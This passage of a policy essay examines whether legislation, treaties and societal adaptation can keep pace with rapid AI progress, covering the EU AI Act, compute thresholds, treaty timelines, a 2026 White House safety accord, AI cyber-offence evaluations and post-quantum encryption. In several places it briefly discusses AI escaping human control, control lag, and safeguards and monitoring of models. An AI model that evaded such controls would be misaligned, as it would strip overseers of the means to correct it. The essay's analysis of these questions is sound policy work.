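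Human research effort grows only about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to match human research effort within 20 years. In a scenario they call conservative, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

The argument is weakest on physical work, because thinking alone cannot finish a drug trial or build a laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design much better experiments, and that rapid progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slower fields. This may meet their definition of a century's progress, but new theorems would put less pressure on legislators than new weapons and medicines. In a footnote, they also try a less favourable formula, in which additional researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times the effort then produces only about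 13 times the present rate of progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

### How long takeoff might last

Many people now expect AGI soon but differ on what would follow. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks these differences explain most of the remaining disagreement about how urgent the risk is. She asks how fast physical technology would improve if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists in 2028. On the fast view, AI far beyond human ability arrives within months and then invents centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI first has to automate physical work such as making chips, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff, because they think AI would make research only modestly faster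 or just keep it from slowing down.

In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave only 26% and 43% when run with his own estimates. Lifland raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Takeoff lasted months in some simulations and stalled in others until developers got more compute. Kokotajlo trusted the model less about takeoff than about arrival dates, and he did not expect much evidence on the question within the following year.

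Several estimates from November 2026 are shorter. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. Davidson is uncertain whether they can. Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to fit so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards.

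A small change in assumptions can delay the forecast date by more than a year. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model by separating two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which AI can practise because it can check the answer. The second is knowing whether what is being measured is worth improving, which researchers may learn only from real use. If both improve at the rate the original model assumes, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in June 2027. If the second, harder kind improves at a sixth of that rate, it arrives in February 2029. The lower rate is assumed, not measured, so the result shows that the date is sensitive to this rate but not that 2029 is more likely.

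The forecast also depends on the model's design. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and criticises the larger model because changing one of its parameters could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. But METR published this in February, before its own evidence from Anthropic made the slower dates look less likely.

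Most of these estimates have takeoff lasting less time than a law that takes five years to make. If takeoff lasts under three years, legislators who start work on such a law when takeoff begins will finish after it ends. They could still use existing powers, which is a strong reason to create such powers before takeoff begins. On the sceptics' view, legislators would have much longer.

### What can wait for more capable AI

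One objection to preparing now is that superintelligence could do the work better. On this view, people should work only on alignment, because an aligned superintelligence can solve the remaining problems, and other preparations will not matter if superintelligence is misaligned.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that early work on some problems has limited value. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late in takeoff, though they would still like a few people to develop expertise.

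Other problems could arise before AI is able to solve them. AI might distort public debate before it can help repair the damage. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If that group then controlled a later superintelligence, the superintelligence could hardly restore the balance of power. Treaties and new institutions take years to establish, even with excellent advice. People can sometimes act now to postpone a problem until they have better help. For example, governments could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now.

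People also have to be able to use AI's help when it arrives. Procurement and privacy rules might keep officials from using the best AI at a critical moment, and officials who don't trust it might ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing these obstacles early, because even a few months could matter during takeoff.

Google DeepMind would postpone work on a risk if the capability behind it is not yet in sight, while MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether the opportunity to act will close before the danger arrives. Large-scale industry in space is not in sight, so by Google DeepMind's test it could wait, but governments may soon set the precedents for it. For laws and treaties, MacAskill and Moorhouse's test is more useful because it accounts for the time they take to put in place.

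### When safeguards can keep up

A slow response does not always leave people unprotected. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe "control lag" as a situation in which

time between important changes to AI systems < time needed to assess them and respond.

This inequality matters if the new system can do something dangerous that the existing rules don't cover. It doesn't show that safeguards are failing, or even falling further behind, because existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or its developer may be able to wait until new ones are ready. A rule that a human operator must approve every AI command to a power station applies to next month's model without amendment, but a threshold for training compute may need revising as soon as developers find another way to improve their models.

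Sienicki and Sienicki also describe the problem as a gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them. This gap can widen while safeguards remain adequate, or stay the same when they were already inadequate. Capability and control have no common unit of measurement, so a general claim that AI is outpacing regulation is hard to test. It is easier to test whether a particular safeguard would stop a particular harmful action.

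If 50 years' worth of technological change happened during a five-year legislative process, the new technology would not necessarily all be unregulated. Laws already in force need no more lead time, so the latest start date applies only to new measures. Postponing a release can also give legislators time to catch up, but it offers little protection if the danger comes from a system the company already uses internally. Companies may also be unwilling to wait. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

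## How long laws and international agreements take

The licensing law in the earlier examples took five years to pass and enforce, but real lead times vary widely. The European Union needed a little over five years before it could enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, while China put its first chatbot rules into force four months after publishing a draft. The treaties that people most often cite as models for AI took 15 to 26 years.

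### Why rules tend to come late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty of controlling a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

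This is the Collingridge dilemma, and the evidence dilemma in AI policy is a recent version of it. Collingridge doubted that better prediction would help, and he advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse.

In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Legal scholars call the resulting gap the "pacing problem". Passing laws faster would narrow the gap, but it would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still not know what the laws should say. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else.

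### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone. That worked for software with a single purpose, but ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, in November 2022, and the same model could screen job applicants or write a poem. The negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models.

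Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The descriptions of what AI could do come from different tests, so they show the direction of change better than its speed.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | What leading AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | Write fluent paragraphs, but often lose the thread |
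| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | Hold a conversation and write short programs |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Pass many professional exams |
| February 2025 | First eight bans apply | Reliably do some programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Reach gold-medal level on Mathematical Olympiad problems |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | Do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability |
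| December 2026 | Ninth ban applies | Solve a Millennium Prize problem |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses apply | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | Unknown |

The rules on general-purpose models took five years and three months to get from proposal to the first day of enforcement. They took three years and eight months counting from ChatGPT's release, which is a fairer starting point because the Commission could hardly have planned for it.

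The last two dates in the table are later than originally planned. The Act was due to cover high-risk uses from August 2026 and high-risk AI inside products from August 2027. By June 2026 Parliament and the member states had adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved these dates back by 16 and 12 months.

One reason was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, which helps a firm that has to prove, for example, that its hiring software is accurate enough. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request. By then, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those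 models to a code of practice instead, which does not carry the same legal presumption.

The delay did not satisfy the Act's critics either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU mostly gave itself more time with the amendments.

Enforcement also starts slowly. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator when the Commission gained its powers over AI models on 2 August. More than three months later, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including their number and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports on an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the Act's strictest duties depend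 on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check figures such as a developer's compute use, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

### Amendments and faster laws

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the law was ready only about seven months later. The same package added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, this ban takes effect in December 2026, just over a year after the proposal.

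*The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis from about mid-2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend. The Omnibus is fairly weak evidence against that prediction, because companies rarely fight a law that gives them more time, and few people defend "nudification" apps. An amendment that imposed large costs on the leading developers would probably take longer.

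China's regulators moved faster still, publishing draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and putting them into force that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites these "Interim Measures" as an attempt to reduce the risks of synthetic content. The measures didn't need a new act of the legislature, and China could add to them later, as it did in 2025 with rules on labelling AI-generated content.

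Democracies can also move faster than the EU did. California's governor vetoed a bill on leading AI models in September 2024, and the legislature passed a milder one a year later. The milder bill took effect in January 2026, just under two years after the first was introduced. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Five years therefore seems about right for a comprehensive law that 27 countries write from scratch, but too long for an amendment or a narrow law. If the danger arrives in 2030 and the point of no return comes in 2028, work on a law that takes five years had to start by 2023, but work on an amendment that takes one year can start as late as 2027, provided there is already a law to amend.

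### Rules that count training compute

Several legislators have used training compute to pick out the models that deserve extra scrutiny. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden's order on AI, set its main threshold for reporting to the government ten times as high.

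A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the figure is harder to dispute than the result of a test of whether a model is dangerous. But compute is an input, and its link to what a model can do is getting weaker.

Consider a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and training data of 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so

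6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24,

which is below the EU's threshold. Running the model takes about two calculations per parameter per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore uses 10^14 calculations, and an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 10^16. The second answer gets a hundred times as much compute and may solve problems that the first could not, but the model's legal status stays the same. Even a million such answers would use only a thousandth of the compute in the threshold, and the Act doesn't count them anyway.

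The EU's AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, weeks before the first reasoning models came out. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that the technique behind these models had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Better algorithms also weaken the threshold. If software efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2027 can use about 4 × 10^23 calculations to match a model that took 10^25 to train in 2024. The new model would be as capable as the one legislators had in mind, but its training would take only 1/27 of the threshold.

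The AI Act partly allows for this. Its count of training compute includes reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic training data, so developers can't avoid the threshold by moving compute from the first stage of training to a later one. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The leading companies' largest models are far above 10^25 operations, so the rule still covers them. It is most likely to miss smaller models that reason at length, including ones that anybody can download. Raising the threshold would exclude more of these models, while lowering it would cover many harmless ones. Capability tests would be a better basis for the rule if developers could not tune models to pass them and models could not recognise them.

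### How long treaties took

No national law covers developers everywhere, so many people want a treaty. Three precedents come up repeatedly:

| Problem | Early warning | Binding rules in force | Years | Same interval counted from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1974, research by Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | 1989, Montreal Protocol | 15 | 2038 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945, Franck Report by Manhattan Project scientists | 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 | 2048 |
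| Climate change | 1979, Charney Report to the US government | 2005, Kyoto Protocol | 26 | 2049 |

The last column counts from 2023, when Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings and governments held their first summit on AI safety. Even at the pace of the quickest of the three, a treaty would enter into force in 2038. That is the median date in Ord's forecast for transformative AI, and eleven years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

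These intervals depend on what counts as the warning. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and counting from then would make the climate interval 109 years. For AI, counting from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* would make every date in the last column nine years earlier.

Agreements didn't always solve the problem once they were in force. Five countries had already tested nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only in richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Montreal Protocol succeeded, partly because countries didn't wait for a complete solution before adopting it. The first version only halved the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, but it let member countries tighten the schedule without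 ratifying a new treaty each time. Within five years they had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes.

As in the ozone case, AI has few leading producers, but a more capable model has no obvious substitute, and compliance is harder to check. The Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a harmless language model or something with military uses.

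A shock can make the process much faster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a treaty was in force that required countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The treaty was easy to agree on because it asked governments only to share information, but six months is still remarkably fast. The Centre for Future Generations suspects that meaningful cooperation on AI may likewise become possible only after serious incidents. Relying on this means assuming that the first serious incident will leave enough time to act.

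### International talks in 2026

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN's record suggests this will be difficult. Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. It produced an interim and a final report, and the General Assembly adopted several resolutions. In August 2025, 22 months after Guterres set up the body, the Assembly settled the terms of a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can make binding rules, though Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh present these steps as continuous progress towards global governance.

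Smaller groups of countries have moved faster but agreed on less. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign, and on 9 November it launched its own Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies joined. Its signers agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

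The companies that signed Macron's Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document is too weak. That seems fair, because it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Its most useful part may be the alerts, which resemble what governments managed to agree on after Chernobyl.

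American opposition is a larger obstacle than slow procedure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports a plan, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the US government objects that international regulation would hold back innovation. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss it with Congress but said it would take time.

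### Executive orders, company policies and the White House accord

A president can act faster than most parliaments by issuing an order without waiting for the legislature. Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023 and gave government agencies up to 270 days for many of their tasks. Nine months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that the agencies had completed all of the 270-day actions on schedule. But the order applied mainly to the government itself, and the next president could also cancel it without the legislature, as President Trump did in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a catalogue of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct.

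Trump's June 2026 order relies more on cooperation. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises it as a call for the government to work with companies to protect computer systems and American technology, while reducing burdensome regulation.

Companies can write rules for themselves even faster. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A company can change such a policy within weeks to address a new danger, but it can also weaken the policy just as quickly, and outsiders usually can't enforce it. One European expert whom Ojanen and colleagues consulted said that developers in the UK had promised early access for safety testing and then not provided it.

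The White House accord combines the two approaches. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It contained no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

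| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members check compliance by then |

The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, so it is one of the few measures that could make a difference if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Its controls also address a relevant danger, since the White House says they should keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

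However, a company can meet every deadline before any audit is done, because there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, which the companies will write themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but somebody needs to decide who is qualified to audit and whether auditors can be independent of the clients who pay them.

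Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, the companies would already have teams, auditors and standards in place, so the law would take less time to put into effect.

### Whether regulation can keep up

In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed European experts on this question using a policy Delphi, a method meant to bring out disagreements rather than produce a consensus. Of the 22 first-round respondents, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Only 28% thought it likely that strong instruments of global governance would exist by the end of the decade, although 86% considered them desirable.

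Only 22 of the 203 people invited took part, so the 81% represents 18 people, and just two of the 22 came from industry. The question also combines two claims. An expert who believes that the main rules will work but that some gaps will appear could have answered "likely".

The experts differed on how much the lag matters. One called it "an old argument and not universally true", because laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, are technology-neutral and regulate what people do, whatever tools they use. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies to both a prejudiced manager and a biased AI system. Authorities can also apply such laws quickly. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, a year before researchers invented the transformer, and Italy's data protection authority used it to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release. OpenAI restored the service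 about a month later with better privacy notices and age checks.

The argument is persuasive for familiar harms if the authorities act. Some of the experts thought large language models were hardly compatible with the GDPR but had spread anyway. Old laws can also be hard to apply to new systems. The European Commission considers existing law insufficient partly because it may be impossible to find out why an AI system rejected a job applicant, which makes unfair treatment difficult to prove.

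The argument is much weaker for catastrophic harm, because most technology-neutral laws punish or compensate after the event. A company that contributed to a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful, and a verdict would come too late for the victims.

Passing laws quickly also has risks. If the EU had passed its 2021 draft within a year, the AI Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Centre for Future Generations worries that even the Act as passed was premature and could commit institutions to the wrong course, since it leaves out defence, labour market disruption and the concentration of power. The compute threshold is one example of the risk, because it began to lose its meaning within months.

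But a mistake in a law does lasting damage only if nobody can correct it, so Collingridge's advice about technologies also applies to laws. A legislature can set an expiry date or let a regulator adjust the technical details, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with their schedule. When Ojanen and colleagues asked experts what would keep the AI Act up to date, they ranked such updates second, behind enough money and staff for enforcement and ahead of technology-neutral definitions. One expert was hopeful about the Act's provisions for changing the law but said past updates had been slow.

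## How long society takes to adapt

A law can require a hospital to protect its computers, but the hospital still has to find the money and staff to do it. Firms, public services and individuals all have to make similar changes, which take from a few hours to more than a decade.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI while taking as given what AI can do and who has access to it. A hospital's backup generator counts as adaptation because it limits the damage if somebody uses AI to attack the power grid, but a ban on releasing a model doesn't, because it restricts access. Bernardi and colleagues also want restrictions on models, but expect them to become less practical as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth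 of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular employees. Suppose the criminal uses AI to write them, hoping to steal designs from an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff to recognise such emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can still remedy some of the harm. For example, if it has stored false documents among the real ones, the stolen designs are less useful to a foreign buyer.

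Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. A company facing AI-written phishing emails first assesses the risk, including how convincing the emails are and whom a criminal would target. It then compares possible responses, their costs and the useful work they would hinder. Finally, it adopts the best ones and measures whether they work, perhaps by sending its own staff fake phishing emails. The results feed into the next assessment, because the threat will have changed. For example, training staff to look for spelling mistakes no longer helps if AI writes the emails without errors.

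A round of this cycle can take a long time. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond, especially where early damage is hard to undo. They want the first step to start before a capability spreads. As an example, they cite two US research agencies that paid for stronger protection of infrastructure because the agencies expected AI to become good at finding software flaws.

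### The adaptation buffer

The time society has to adapt depends on how quickly a dangerous capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and reaching widely available ones. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, but most attackers can't do it yet.

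The buffer begins when a leading model has the capability, or earlier if researchers can clearly see it coming. It ends when models that almost anyone can use have the capability. These are often open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so users can run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

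Toner doubts that governments can keep a given capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until regulators have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. But she supports modest delays, such as keeping new models private for a while, because they give society more time to adapt before a capability spreads. Better forecasts also give society more time, because it can start preparing earlier.

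The latest estimate of the lag in cyber security comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison for Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. If a safeguard takes two years to put in place, a seven-month lag means defenders have to start 17 months before any leading model has the capability. The lag in biology may be different, and defenders can have less time than the lag suggests if somebody steals a closed model or resells access to it.

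Toner suggests several uses for the time. Governments could help power companies and hospitals prepare for AI-driven attacks, and software firms could build the best models into defensive tools before attackers have anything as good. Governments could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment to guard against biological attacks. Few of these projects would be finished in seven months, but many would already be of some help.

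Defenders might use a leading model to protect themselves from attackers who have only an older one. Toner expects this to help in some cases, but somebody still has to install the fixes. She acknowledges that her strategy could fail if AI progress is very fast and several threats arrive together. A new technique could also make existing open-weight models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control because, although societies have experience with dangerous tools, they have never dealt with machines more capable than humans.

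### Cyber attacks in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how quickly AI models improved in 2026 at breaking into simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, a task the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Within eight months, models were succeeding every time on a much harder network.

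| Reported | Simulated network | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The same network | 6 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Stronger security, no deliberate weak point | 12 of 12 attempts |

The May result came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, so the capability had grown without the release of a new model. In that month's update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute also estimated models' time horizons on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it had estimated that these doubled every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year, and two new models then far exceeded even that trend. The estimate is weakest for the longest tasks, because the institute had only six that would take an expert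 eight hours or more.

The December network, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, which is most of an adaptation buffer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

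The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. It is more worrying as a preview of what open-weight models could do, because their users can remove the safeguards themselves. If the lag stays at 6 to 7 months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra around May or June 2027. That date is rough because Barry measured the lag on benchmarks rather than simulated networks.

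Organisations often take months to fix known weaknesses. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after fixes became available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. In 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows 59 days before the WannaCry attack exploited it, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. There can be good reasons for delay. A hospital can't restart its equipment whenever an update arrives, an update may break older software, and some machines are so old that nobody makes updates for them.

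After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Even installing fixes within hours may sometimes be too slow. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model could exploit browser flaws after the developers had published the fixes but before users received the update.

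AI also helps defenders. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October 2026 alone. But defenders have less freedom to use AI than attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, while a company that lets an agent change its own network risks shutting down the business. For reasons like this, the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

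In early November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones had helped lower attackers' costs. The timing roughly fits a buffer that began with Mythos Preview in April. However, the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, using tools already available to them, so they may not have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview.

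The remedies for familiar security weaknesses are already known, which is encouraging, but many organisations have gone years without applying them. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In that time, a power company can greatly improve its passwords and backups, but it probably can't replace all its old control equipment.

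### Replacing the world's encryption

Adaptation takes longest when nearly every computer has to change. Most systems for exchanging keys and signing documents online rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine. The US standards agency, NIST, nevertheless began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. In March 2025 the NCSC set out a timetable for British organisations:

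| Deadline | What an organisation should have done |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Found the systems that need new encryption and made a plan |
| 2031 | Replaced the encryption in the most important ones |
| 2035 | Finished the switch |

From the start of NIST's search to the end of the switch is 19 years. For information that has to stay secret, even 2035 may be late, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the condition for safety as

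time to switch + time the data must stay secret < time until somebody can break the old encryption.

If a hospital switches in 2035 and its records must stay private for ten years, the old encryption has to hold until 2045.

Parts of the switch have gone much faster. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that over half of the human-initiated traffic it carried used quantum-resistant encryption. A few companies make most browsers and run much of the web's infrastructure, so they could make the change for their users. Card terminals and factory controllers are maintained by thousands of separate owners, so nobody can make the change for all of them.

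AI has made the timetable less certain. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main replacements, with results found by one of its internal models. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

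The same week, US officials called for a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The old encryption may therefore fail before 2035, and somebody may also find a weakness in its replacement. Organisations can partly protect themselves by using the old and new encryption together, so that an attacker has to break both, and by designing systems whose encryption is easy to change.

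A case from July shows that a technology is easier to correct before it spreads. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, after experts had studied HAWK for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which they could do because nobody was using it yet. A serious flaw in one of the finished standards would start another switch lasting years.

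### Jobs

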